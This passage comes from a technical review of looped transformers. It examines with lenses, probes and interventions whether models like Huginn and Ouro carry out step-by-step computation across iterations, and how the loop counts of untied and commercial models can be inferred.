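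Huginn got only 19% of the 2,000 problems right. Lu and colleagues selected 67 correct answers in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits, and tracked each digit's rank among all possible next tokens. Both digits rose quickly in the first few iterations, with the final answer ranked higher. Around iteration 6, the intermediate result overtook it in most examples, which might mean that the model was revising its answer in light of the intermediate result. But because the intermediate result did not rank higher at the start, Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a step-by-step chain, though they do not rule one out.

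The test has two weaknesses. It used the word "the" as its baseline, but any digit should overtake "the" once the model is predicting a number, so a random digit would have been a stricter control. The curves also average over 67 problems, which could blur steps that happen at different iterations in different problems.

A second result, which doesn't depend on any lens, is Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 3.1% with four iterations to 4.9% with 32 and did not improve further up to 256. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly the answers were scored. Huginn's computation in the loop therefore does not substitute for writing out the steps.

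Sesodia and colleagues did find intermediate nodes in order in their ring models, and they offer two explanations for the difference. First, Lu and colleagues trained no probes, and on the ring, probes usually found hops that the logit lens missed. Second, Huginn was trained with random loop counts and gradients from only the last eight iterations, while each ring model could adapt its pace to one fixed loop count.

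The second explanation is plausible but untested. Random counts may prevent a model from settling on one pace, even though the models of Kohli and colleagues learned long chains with them.

The first explanation is less convincing for language models, because there too a probe can miss information that is present. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether a probe could find a digit that was simply copied from the question. He made ten versions of each word problem, differing in a single digit, and subtracted their average state to remove everything they had in common. After this subtraction, a probe on Ouro-1.4B identified the digit at the last token of the prompt in 92% to 97% of cases. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, did so in only 15% to 23%, where guessing gives 10%.

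On prompts that differ only in their numbers, such as bare additions, an ordinary probe read both numbers with at least 96% accuracy. The ring prompts are similarly uniform, which probably helped the probes of Sesodia and colleagues. If the same kind of probe were trained on Huginn with varied word problems and found no intermediate results, Huginn might still be computing them.

### Every iteration goes through the same stages

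Blayney and colleagues looked at what each layer does within an iteration and how this changes from one iteration to the next. Suppose that Huginn's loop has reached a fixed point h*, so that its four layers map h* back to itself:

B₄(B₃(B₂(B₁(h*)))) = h*

Applying B₁ to both sides shows that the state after the first layer, B₁(h*), also returns to itself four layers later. The same is true of the states after the second and third layers. A settled loop therefore passes through the same four states in the same order at every iteration, which Blayney and colleagues call a constant cyclic trajectory. Someone who sees only this trajectory can't tell iteration 20 from iteration 21.

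Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 iterations on math problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the last iteration. Huginn quickly approached its final cycle of states, as did one of Prairie and colleagues' models and a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a loop. Ouro-1.4B kept drifting, and experiments with untrained 12-layer networks suggest why. With input injection, which feeds the input into every iteration, most arrangements of normalization produced stable fixed points. No arrangement was stable without it. Ouro has no input injection, and its arrangement of normalization was unstable even with injection.

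Tokens may settle more often in the larger version of Ouro. Olszowiec and colleagues count a token as settled if the last changes to its state are less than a quarter as large as the first. Over six iterations, 93% to 96% of tokens in Ouro-2.6B met this looser standard, but only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B.

Studies of ordinary language models divide the layers into stages. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build a general representation of the text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. To measure the first stage, Blayney and colleagues define a mixing score:

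mixing score = average over tokens i of H(a_i) / log(i)

Here a_i is token i's attention distribution over the i tokens it can see, and H is the entropy of that distribution. A score of 0 means every token attends to a single token, and a score of 1 means every token attends equally to all the tokens it can see.

In Ouro, the mixing score changes over one iteration much as it does over the full depth of a Llama model, and the pattern repeats in the next iteration. The other stages also repeat. In Ouro's later iterations, the logit lens's accuracy starts high, falls in the early layers and rises again toward the end. The early layers therefore convert the state from a next-token prediction back into a general representation, and the later layers then make a new prediction. This makes Ouro's third iteration more like a second revision of its prediction than the third step of a calculation.

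The comparison fits Huginn less well, because its mixing pattern matches no ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues know of. They attribute this to Huginn's repeated normalization of the residual stream. But Huginn also improves the same representation over many iterations. The accuracy of linear probes for the answers to ARC-Easy questions rose for about ten iterations and then leveled off.

If one iteration of Ouro is a complete pass, it should often be enough to find the next token. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the iteration after which the most likely token no longer changed. In Ouro and two other models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the models' answers were final after the first iteration. In Huginn, only 33% were, and it took 8 to 11 iterations for 90% to become final.

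Much of this contrast comes from the size of the blocks. Huginn needs more iterations to settle on a prediction, but not obviously more computation. One iteration of Ouro-1.4B contains 24 layers, while eight to eleven iterations of Huginn, including its prelude and coda, take only 36 to 48 layer evaluations.

The repeated stages can also reveal T_train, but only in an unstable model. Ouro's stages drift from their usual pattern beyond the trained number of iterations. Blayney and colleagues reproduced this drift in small models, trained with at most 16 iterations, where they could set how much of the old state each iteration keeps. A model that kept a quarter of the old state repeated its stages unchanged up to iteration 128, while one that kept all of it drifted and predicted text less well outside the training range.

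Prediction accuracy gives a similar clue. Olszowiec and colleagues ran the Ouro models, which normally use four iterations, for six iterations and measured how well each one predicted the next token of the prompt. Ouro-2.6B was best at iteration 4 on all five sets of prompts, and Ouro-1.4B at iteration 3 or 4. The versions with additional training in written reasoning also use four iterations, but they were best at iteration 1 or 2 on most sets. The most accurate iteration is therefore a guide to the count only for the original models.

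### Small steps within a loop, larger moves between loops

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 with three separate loops: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within each loop, the changes to the hidden state shrank quickly, typically over five to ten iterations. The state moved much further when it passed from one loop to the next.

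Successive changes within a loop also pointed in different directions. Late in training, the cosine between one change and the next settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of 49 to 60 degrees, so the state was turning while still moving partly in its earlier direction. Pappone and colleagues describe the changes as increasingly orthogonal, but orthogonal changes would be 90 degrees apart.

Such large moves could help an observer find the boundaries between loops with different weights, but they don't help count iterations in Huginn or Ouro, which each have only one loop. Pappone and colleagues studied a single model. They averaged their measurements over tokens and made no interventions, so they can't show what the small changes do.

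### Comparing iterations with the Jacobian lens

A more direct way to tell two iterations apart is to compare their effects. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid do this with an instrument that other researchers developed for ordinary transformers. It measures how a small change in the state at layer v affects the state at a later target layer t, averaged over many prompts:

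J_v = average of ∂h_t / ∂h_v

To read a state at layer v, one multiplies it by J_v and applies the output head. The result approximates what the state will contribute to the prediction at the target.

A looped model needs an adjustment called virtual unrolling, in which Wang and Reid treat each run of a layer as a separate layer. This gives 192 layers for Ouro-2.6B (48 layers, four iterations) and 68 for Huginn with 16 iterations. Ordinary recording software would overwrite a layer's state on each run and keep only the last one, so the adapted software stores the state from every run separately. Wang and Reid then computed the average derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

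They first used the model's last layer as the target for every lens. These lenses did not reveal the loop. The maps from two visits to the same physical layer of Ouro had an average cosine similarity of 0.676, slightly below the average of 0.711 for all pairs of virtual layers.

Aiming the lenses at the end of each iteration made the loop visible. In a 16-iteration run of Huginn, the lenses for iterations 8 and 12 were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9991 between maps that start equally far from their targets. When the starting points were misaligned by one iteration, the cosine was 0.43. Ouro's iterations matched less closely, with cosines of 0.81 to 0.99 and an average of 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs of maps.

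Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn applies the same average transformation at every iteration. The figure of 0.9991 is weaker support for this than it seems, because convergence alone would produce it. If the states at iterations 8 and 12 are nearly the same, the derivatives of the same block at those states must be nearly the same too. Ouro shows the same tendency. Its closest match (0.988) is between iterations 3 and 4, when most of its predictions are already final. This comparison provides the least information about the early iterations, where a chain of steps would have to take place.

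An average can also hide differences in what the iterations do. The lenses could be identical whether the loop moves one node along the ring per iteration or only refines a finished answer.

The lenses also show how independent the iterations are. For a single prompt, the effect of a path through the network is exactly the product of the effects of its two halves. For averages over prompts, this holds only if the halves vary independently. Suppose each half multiplies a signal by 1 for one prompt and by 3 for another. The true average effect is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the product of the two averages is 2 × 2 = 4. Wang and Reid cut paths at the end of an iteration and compared the true average map with the product of the two halves' average maps.

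| Model | Lenses at matching points of different iterations | True average map against the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.81–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Huginn | 0.9991 (iterations 8 and 12) | 0.25–0.84 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer | – | 0.69–0.95 |

Ouro's iterations are nearly separable, so one can measure each alone and multiply the results. This is probably because its training required a readable prediction at the end of every iteration. Huginn's iterations look alike on average, but what each one does to a particular prompt depends on what the previous ones did, so measuring them separately misrepresents their combined effect.

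### How long a result lasts

The two models also carry results forward differently. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In iteration 1, the middle layers contained only words like "boots" and "footwear". From iteration 2 on, they contained "Italy". But the average maps from the middle of iteration 2 to the middle of iteration 3 did not carry "Italy" across, although both contained it. Wang and Reid infer that each iteration turns its result into a prediction and the next iteration works out the concept again.

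Their interventions support this. They replaced one concept in the middle of Ouro's computation with another and counted how often the answer changed to match. It did so in 38% of 192 trials when they replaced the concept in iterations 2, 3 and 4, but in 21% when they replaced it only in iteration 2. In the failed trials, the new answer had usually reached the top ranks by the end of iteration 2, and then the original answer returned.

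Huginn keeps results readable for longer. For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the answer "Tokyo" was readable by iteration 2 or 3 and stayed readable through iteration 16. This depended on the repeated input, not just on storage in the state. When Wang and Reid cut off that input from iteration 8 onward, the median rank of the latent answers worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they switched the input to a different question partway through, the model answered the new question in all 30 tests, even when only the last few iterations remained, and the old answer faded within about two iterations.

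Huginn's late states therefore contain very little information about how many iterations came before them. The state at iteration 12 depends mainly on the text and the last couple of iterations, and it would look much the same at iteration 30. Ouro's four iterations are easier to tell apart because the predictions improve from one to the next. After iteration 3, the most likely token matches the final one 92% of the time. The iterations can be ordered by how close the prediction is to its final form, but this doesn't identify a separate task for each one.

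Experiments that disable part of an iteration are also harder to interpret in these models than on the ring. Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers when Wang and Reid removed the single direction that represented a concept in iteration 2, but only six when they removed ten directions. Later iterations had repaired the damage from the first removal, so that result alone would wrongly suggest that iteration 2 was unnecessary.

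### Why the inference fails on ordinary text

Ordinary text has no list of correct steps like the nodes on the ring, and the steps a researcher would write down may not be the ones the model takes. When Huginn was asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, it answered the euro. A person would count two steps, finding the country and then its currency. Wang and Reid found almost no trace of Italy in any of Huginn's layers, so the model apparently skipped the first step and probably went straight from "currency" and "2002" to "euro".

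When the number of steps is unknown, researchers sometimes use difficulty as a stand-in for H, and the results conflict. In the examples that Wang and Reid examined, the answers to harder questions took more iterations to become readable. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no such effect on a set of math problems graded from 1 to 5. The number of times the most likely token changed during the loop differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest grades. One possible reason is that the models could spread their work on the math problems over many written tokens, but had to answer Wang and Reid's riddles at once.

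A second problem is that a language model does several things at once. Ouro correctly answered the question about the boot-shaped country with "the Italian lira", but from iteration 2 onward its states contained both "Italy" and the wrong answer "euro". "Italy" grew stronger through the last iteration, although a person would need it only until they reached "lira". The states also carry information about the computation itself. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on Ouro's hidden states predicted whether the upcoming answer would be right. The probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 76% of the time, while the model's confidence in its tokens did so about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

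With so much information in one state, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model computed the value. Merin gave Ouro-1.4B problems of the form a + b − c, in which the sum a + b is never written. He found a faint trace of this sum while the model was writing its answer. But a + b also equals the answer plus c, so a model that found the answer another way and still held c would leave the same trace. Replacing the part of the state that represents the sum changed the digit the model wrote in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Merin leaves open whether the model uses the sum.

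The readings also depend on the layer and the lens. Lu and colleagues applied both of their lenses to the same Huginn states. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer". Someone who followed all the layers with only the logit lens would see numbers disappear and return at every iteration, and might mistake this for a sequence of operations.

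The Jacobian lens has a similar weakness. A lens for Huginn works only for the last one or two iterations before its target. When Wang and Reid used targets at four of the 16 iterations, concepts seemed to accumulate as the loop went on. With a target at every iteration, the trend disappeared over most of the loop. The lens also can't detect information that doesn't affect the next token at that moment, which could include an intermediate result stored for later use.

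Finally, many language tasks depend more on finding information than on performing a series of steps. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models questions whose answers were stated in the prompt, and measured how strongly the last token attended to the answer. At iteration 1, no model attended to the answer more than it would have if its attention were spread evenly. By iteration 3, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer had grown 16-fold, to about twice the even level. Huginn reached a similar level more gradually. The task requires only one lookup, so the extra iterations strengthened that lookup instead of adding new steps.

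Even two lookups need not happen in separate iterations. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies two-step lookups that Ouro gets wrong after iteration 1 and right after iteration 3. To test whether later iterations redirect the search, it moves attention queries from iteration 3 into iteration 1. An iteration that corrects an earlier search adds to T_use without adding to H.

A rise in accuracy with the loop count also does not by itself show that each iteration performs one more arithmetic step. When Ouro-1.4B answered GSM8K problems without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 6.5% after one iteration to 23% after four. Merin found that almost all of this gain came at iteration 2, where Ouro also improved on tests that involve no arithmetic.

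## Testing whether an ordinary stack of layers hides a loop

An ordinary network could also contain a loop if several of its separately stored layers perform the same operation. The loop is easy to detect when a developer has saved a looped model as an untied stack, with one copy of the block per iteration. If the same four layers appear eight times in a 32-layer file, the block has four layers and the loop count is eight. But different weights don't rule out a loop, because reordering the hidden units of one copy's MLP changes its matrices without changing what it computes.

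When developers train every layer separately, the layers don't end up identical, so the observer has to test whether some of them are similar enough to replace one another.

### Pulling layers together during training

*T-REX* (2026), short for Tied Recurrence Extraction, makes layers similar on purpose:

1. Give every layer its own weights and train the network as usual.
2. From time to time, move the layers' weights toward their common average.
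3. After training, set all the layers to that average, which leaves a single layer that repeats.

Suppose two layers differ in one weight, and each move halves the gap between the two values. If training pushes the values apart by p between moves, the gap after each move settles at p, because (p + p)/2 = p. The push is proportional to the learning rate, so the gap shrinks toward zero as the learning rate does. *T-REX* reports that the layers converge to their average as the learning rate decays.

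The method did better than both tied and untied transformers on unfamiliar test cases in computing distances, solving mazes and following paths through graphs. A proposed explanation is that letting the layers differ temporarily helps them escape poor solutions in which a tied model gets stuck. Such comparisons depend on what the researchers hold equal. Zhang and colleagues found that full untying hurt performance at equal parameter counts but appeared to help slightly when they let the number of parameters grow with the number of distinct layers.

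*T-REX* creates a loop and doesn't test whether one was already there. The developers choose which layers to merge, and this choice sets the loop count.

### Fitting repeated blocks to a finished network

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, looked for loops in networks that nobody had trained to loop. They studied vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their hypothesis is that a small number k of blocks, each repeated several times, can reproduce the hidden state h(ℓ) after every layer ℓ:

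average over images of ‖h(ℓ) − B_k^(n_k)( ⋯ B_1^(n_1)(h(0)))‖ ≤ ε, with n_1 + ⋯ + n_k = ℓ

Here B_j^(n_j) means block j applied n_j times, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. Each block is a single layer. Matching every intermediate state, not just the output, prevents one block from computing the whole output while the others contribute nothing.

They tested the hypothesis on a 12-layer version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta:

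1. Run 10,000 images through the model and compute the cosine similarity between the hidden states after every pair of layers.
2. Choose k and divide the layers into k consecutive groups, so that the states within each group are as similar as possible. With k = 2, the groups are layers 1–7 and 8–12. With k = 3, the second group splits into 8–10 and 11–12.
3. Train one block for each group to reproduce that group's states. At first, part of the training gives the block the original model's correct state as input. Later the block has to continue from its own output.
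4. Join the blocks and train them together.

The change of input in step 3 is essential. Blocks trained only on correct states scored 3.9% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photos, because their small errors accumulated over the repetitions. Training them on their own outputs as well raised the score to 72.7%, and further improvements brought the three-block model to 83.0%. The table also gives a segmentation score, which measures how well the model's outlines of objects overlap with the correct ones.

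| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| original, 12 distinct layers | 84.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 repeated blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 |
| 3 repeated blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 |
| 2 repeated blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 |

How many distinct blocks are enough to approximate DINOv2 depends on the task and the error tolerance. On ImageNet, two blocks keep the loss within 3.5 points, but keeping it within 2 points takes three, and even four lose more than 1 point. On segmentation, all three versions lose more than 3.5 points. A tied approximation therefore gives a number of blocks that is sufficient for a given task and tolerance, but may not be the minimum, since better training might achieve the same error with fewer.

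The method gives each block one iteration for every layer it replaces, so the total is 12 by construction and the method doesn't measure the number of iterations.

The blocks are also not fully tied. A small network in each block, with about 40,000 parameters, converts the layer number into scales for the attention, the MLP and the output. Adding it raised accuracy by 2.5 points in one comparison. These scales therefore preserve some of the differences between the original layers.

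Jacobs and colleagues also tested the groups by replacing layers of DINOv2 with other layers from the same model. Accuracy stayed high when the replacement came from the same group but dropped sharply when it came from a different one. This is stronger evidence that layers in a group share a function than the similarity of their hidden states. However, layers in the same group are also closer together in depth, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

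Another of their results weakens the case for a learned loop. In small experiments, repeated blocks reproduced the hidden states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. An untrained network hasn't learned any procedure to repeat, so a good fit can't by itself show that training produced a loop.

### Why similar layers need not form a loop

Residual connections explain much of the similarity. When a layer adds only a small change, its output is close to its input whatever the layer does. Suppose a hidden state has length 1, and seven layers each add a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to the state and to the other additions. The layers do unrelated things, but the cosine between the state before the first layer and the state after the last is 1/√1.07, or about 0.97, so the layers would appear as one uniform group in a similarity matrix.

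A stricter comparison would be to give two layers the same input, subtract that input from both outputs, and compare what each layer added. In the example, the cosine between any two layers' additions is 0.

Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, make the same objection to the loop interpretation and add an experiment. They replace each group of similar layers with one new layer that runs only once. They use the smallest number of groups that keeps the cosine distance between each group's first and last states within a set limit. A looser limit gives fewer groups, so here too the count depends on the tolerance. Each new layer starts as a copy of the original layer that best imitates the whole group, or as the average of the group's layers if that works better. They then train all the new layers to match the original model's states at the group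 boundaries.

If the repetitions were necessary, single layers should perform much worse than repeated blocks. The table compares the two, with six distinct layers in each case.

| Model and task | Original | Six repeated blocks | Six layers, each run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, ImageNet | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
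| DINOv2, segmentation | 47.3 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| DINOv3, segmentation | 54.9 | 49.1 | 47.4 |

On ImageNet, the single layers did about as well with half the computation. This was a mild test, because each of the six layers replaced only two original layers on average. A harder test used Hibou-B, a 12-layer model for microscope images of tissue, where each new layer replaced four original layers on average. At grading prostate cancer, three single layers scored 93.3 out of 100, three repeated blocks scored 93.6, and the original model scored 93.7.

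The same group of layers can therefore be modeled as a loop with several iterations or as one step, with almost the same accuracy, so fitting a loop to it doesn't show how many steps the computation needs. Segmentation is a partial exception, because the repeated blocks kept an advantage of 1.3 to 1.7 points. Some of the intermediate steps may matter when the output depends on every patch of the image.

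### Repeating the layers of a finished model

Another experiment runs some layers of a trained language model more than once without changing its weights. If those layers formed one step of a hidden loop, running them again might perform another useful step.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that plain repetition almost always makes a model worse. Their explanation comes from calculus. Let g be a group of consecutive layers and F(x) = g(x) − x the change it makes to the hidden state. Running g once is then the same as following the differential equation

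dx/dt = F(x)

from time 0 to time 1 in a single straight step, which is known as Euler's method. Running g twice in full continues to time 2, and the later layers have never learned to handle a state from that time. Chen and colleagues therefore take K smaller steps that still end at time 1:

x ← x + (1/K) (g(x) − x)

For example, suppose that g halves a number, so that F(x) = −0.5x, and start from 1.

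| Passes K | Plain repetition | Smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.586 |

The smaller steps approach 0.607, the exact solution of the equation at time 1. But training adapted the later layers to 0.5, the result of the single rough step, so a more accurate solution isn't necessarily a better input for them. In a toy network that Chen and colleagues trained, the error was 0.015 without repetition, 0.36 with two half steps and 2.88 with two plain passes. For language models, their standard recipe mixes the result of the small steps with the original output of g, which limits how far the state can move.

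The gains on real models were modest. In the best-known result, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B gained 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge. Luck may account for some of that gain, since it is among the best of the 45 combinations of model and benchmark that Chen and colleagues evaluated. The effect also depends on which layers are repeated. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, repeating four middle layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

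Even a reliable gain would not show that the layers hide a loop. If F barely changes over such a short distance, K steps of size 1/K add up to almost exactly the original change. Any group of layers with a slowly varying F can therefore be repeated this way with little effect on the output, whether or not the layers resemble one another. Plain repetition would be a more informative test because it applies the layers' full computation a second time, but repeating layers that way usually fails.

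In October 2026, the Vilnius company Digisensus tried the method on two larger models in *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token. None of the dozens of settings for the first model or the 34 for the second improved MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than chance would explain.

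Running layers 32 to 35 twice changed the 27B model's accuracy by −0.15 points on 12,032 questions (p = 0.61). That p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.3 points, so the test would almost certainly have detected a gain of 2.6 points in this setting. The evidence on Flash-Next is weaker. Its two most promising settings gained 0.30 and 0.10 points on 3,000 questions, with standard errors of about half a point, so a real gain of around one point is still possible. Another 198 graduate-level science questions were too few to give a conclusive result.

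This is one small company's self-published test, and it can't refute the original results. It used different models, in which most layers replace ordinary attention with a running memory, and it scored only the first token of the answer. The technical checks make it more credible than its origin might suggest. When Digisensus ran the extra passes on the 27B model but discarded their result, all 735 test answers matched those of the unmodified model. The same kind of check on Flash-Next initially failed and exposed a bug that would have made every setting look harmful.

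Digisensus also found that plain repetition of layers 16 to 19 produced a misleading improvement in Flash-Next. The model often begins its answer with a word instead of a letter. Repeating the layers made a letter more likely, adding 7.75 points of probability across all the options, right and wrong. Among the letters alone, the probability of the correct one rose by only 0.15 points. Someone who measured only the raw probability of the correct letter could have mistaken a change in answer format for better reasoning.

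### Models grown by copying layers

Some untied models are built by copying layers. In depth growing, developers train a shallow network, copy layers from its middle to make it deeper, and continue training. The copies start out identical to the originals and then change independently. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with looped ones. The table shows some of its results for models with an effective depth of 24 layers. MIDAS and LIDAS are two ways of choosing which layers to copy, and "4 + 4 × 4 + 4" means a four-layer prelude, a four-layer block that runs four times and a four-layer coda.

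| Model | Distinct layers | Loss | Math word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 24 | 1.96 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| grown with MIDAS | 24 | 1.97 | 15.9 | 40.9 |
| grown with LIDAS | 24 | 1.96 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| looped, 4 × 6 | 4 | 2.12 | 3.4 | 33.8 |
| looped, 12 × 2 | 12 | 2.07 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| looped, 4 + 4 × 4 + 4 | 12 | 2.05 | 6.9 | 39.9 |

Growing the model improved reasoning without the higher loss of the looped models, and it took about 20% less training computation than the ordinary model. Two of the three looped models also beat the ordinary one on reasoning primitives, but all three were much worse at math word problems.

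The grown and looped models have similar internal patterns. In LIDAS and in the two looped models with a four-layer block, the size of attention's contribution to the residual stream rises and falls in a four-layer cycle. LIDAS has this cycle because its developers grew it in blocks of four layers. Dividing 24 layers by this period gives six iterations, which is correct for the 4 × 6 model. It is wrong for LIDAS, which runs 24 different layers once each, and for the model with a prelude and coda, whose block runs four times.

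The grown layers can still work somewhat like iterations. Kapl and colleagues repeated a middle block of a grown model at run time, which as much as doubled accuracy on some of the reasoning primitives, even though the model had never looped in training. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a usable loop in an untied stack. But the developers had put near-copies of layers there themselves, so we can't tell from this result whether ordinary training produces them.

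### Do harder problems use more layers?

If an ordinary model completed one step of a problem every few layers, longer problems should keep more of its layers busy. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens and measured how much this changed the computation for later tokens. From these effects they calculated a depth score,

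d = Σ ℓ e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

where e_ℓ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ. In a four-layer model with effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 2.0. If harder problems made the later layers more important, the score would rise.

It did not rise with the difficulty level of competition math problems or with the number of hops in questions that require several facts. Each level had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small effect. In individual arithmetic problems, the numbers needed for later steps also stopped mattering at about the same depth as those needed for earlier ones. Layers in the second half of the model had little effect on later tokens and mostly refined the prediction of the current one.

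Csordás and colleagues then asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version, for every pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. The larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers, as one would expect if many layers make small adjustments. This also means that a layer is not a natural unit for counting steps.

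Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, using a more controlled task. Each story in the task gives a chain of two to ten family relations, and the model has to name the relation between the first and last person in a single token, so it cannot spread the work over several written tokens. They tested models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories per chain length.

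With the logit lens, family words became readable about two thirds of the way through every model. In most smaller models, correct answers first appeared at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, they appeared several layers earlier for short chains. Activation patching, with up to 30 stories per setting, also suggested that models generally use more layers to combine information from longer chains.

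The effect was clearer after fine-tuning on the task, particularly when the researchers let the models lose their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on math used later layers for later steps, and that this pattern was strongest in a model with shared layers. Training on a specific task can thus lead a model to work through the steps layer by layer, a pattern that is faint or absent in general language models.

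Neither study tested whether the layers perform the same operation. A stack of different layers could also need more layers for a longer chain. A stack can spread these steps very unevenly, as the untied ring model did when it followed its hops in order within its last few layers. If answers to ten-hop stories emerge at later layers than answers to two-hop stories, an observer can conclude that depth matters for the task, but cannot convert the difference into a number of iterations.

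## What is known of the loop count in commercial language models

The company behind a commercial model decides what outsiders can examine. Developers published the loop counts below, so nobody had to recover them from a model's behavior. Raschka collects the first four in *looped depth sharing*, a page of his architecture gallery.

| Model | Distinct layers | What repeats | Layer evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
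| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | all layers, twice | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | layers 7–18, three times | 48 |
| Dory1.0 4B | 36 | 20 middle layers, twice by default | 56 |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | layers 27–54, twice | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |

### Nanbeige4.2: a count in the settings

Nanbeige4.2-3B comes from a lab at Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company. Anyone can download its weights and the code that runs them. The loop count is set to 2 by num_loops in configuration_nanbeige.py, and the code for the loop is in modeling_nanbeige.py. The lab's notes on the settings originally left out num_loops. The lab added it after a user pointed out the gap in *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*, a discussion on the model's download page. The same user had been running the model with more than two passes, so the setting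 gives only the default T_run.

Code can contain features that a model doesn't use, so it helps to check what runs. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, repaired the released model for Apple computers. The notes to his repaired copy, *Nanbeige4.2 3B mps fix*, list several advertised features that the settings switch off, leaving ordinary attention and a loop that runs the same 22 layers twice. LiteRT Community's *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, a version for phones, needs 44 slots in its attention cache, one for each layer at each pass.

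Someone who runs a model on their own machine can therefore find the loop count by dividing the number of cache slots by the number of stored layers, if the passes don't share a cache. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the Nanbeige LLM Lab's technical report, says the lab tried sharing but rejected it because the model performed worse. Sharing would have left 22 slots, so the division would have given one pass instead of two.

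Other released files are easier to misread. Dory's configuration lists 72 hidden layers because it counts attention and MLP layers separately, so anyone who used that number as the depth would double the true value. Halloran found that loading Nanbeige4.2 with a standard software library set its position information to zero without warning. The model still wrote fluent text, but it had no information about the order of its tokens. Any convergence measurements on such a copy would have been measurements of a broken model.

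The lab chose two passes by experiment. Compared with a standard transformer, two passes kept about 75% of the "token efficiency", presumably how much the model learns from each training token, and added considerable capacity. More passes improved the model little and made training slower and less stable. In the discussion of the settings, the developers said they had trained small models from scratch with one, two and three passes. Three did better than two, but the gain was much smaller than from one to two, and the loss spiked more often. They call two passes an efficiency trade-off, not a hard stability limit.

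Less is known about what each pass does. A user asked in *Some questions about training* whether the first pass reasons coarsely and the second refines the result. The developers replied that they don't train the passes for such roles, and that the first one seems to form high-level representations instead. They based this on signals they monitored during training but gave no measurements. Since the weights are open, others could test this claim with the probes and interventions already used on Huginn and Ouro.

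### GLM-5.4: a count on the developer's word

Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, introduced GLM-5.4 in November 2026 as its first flagship model with a loop. According to Inc. Russia, the company says that it adapted the earlier base model GLM-5 with additional training and that 28 of that model's layers run twice. This agrees with Raschka's figures, since layers 27 to 54 are 28 layers. The second pass adds 28 layer evaluations to the 78 of a single run through the model, an increase of 36%.

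Nanbeige's developers had found that training a looped model from scratch worked significantly better than converting a finished model. Z.ai probably chose conversion because training a model this large again would be expensive.

Outsiders can't check the count yet. On 24 November, Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reported that Z.ai had not released the weights or set a date for doing so. The company says it will publish them after it finishes strengthening the model's safety. On 2 December it opened paid access for programmers, according to ITHome's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*. The same day, Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish company that makes compressed versions of GLM models, announced early access to new Z.ai models and began offering GLM-5.4 through its own service. Multiverse may therefore have a copy of the weights, but its customers can only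 send prompts and read answers.
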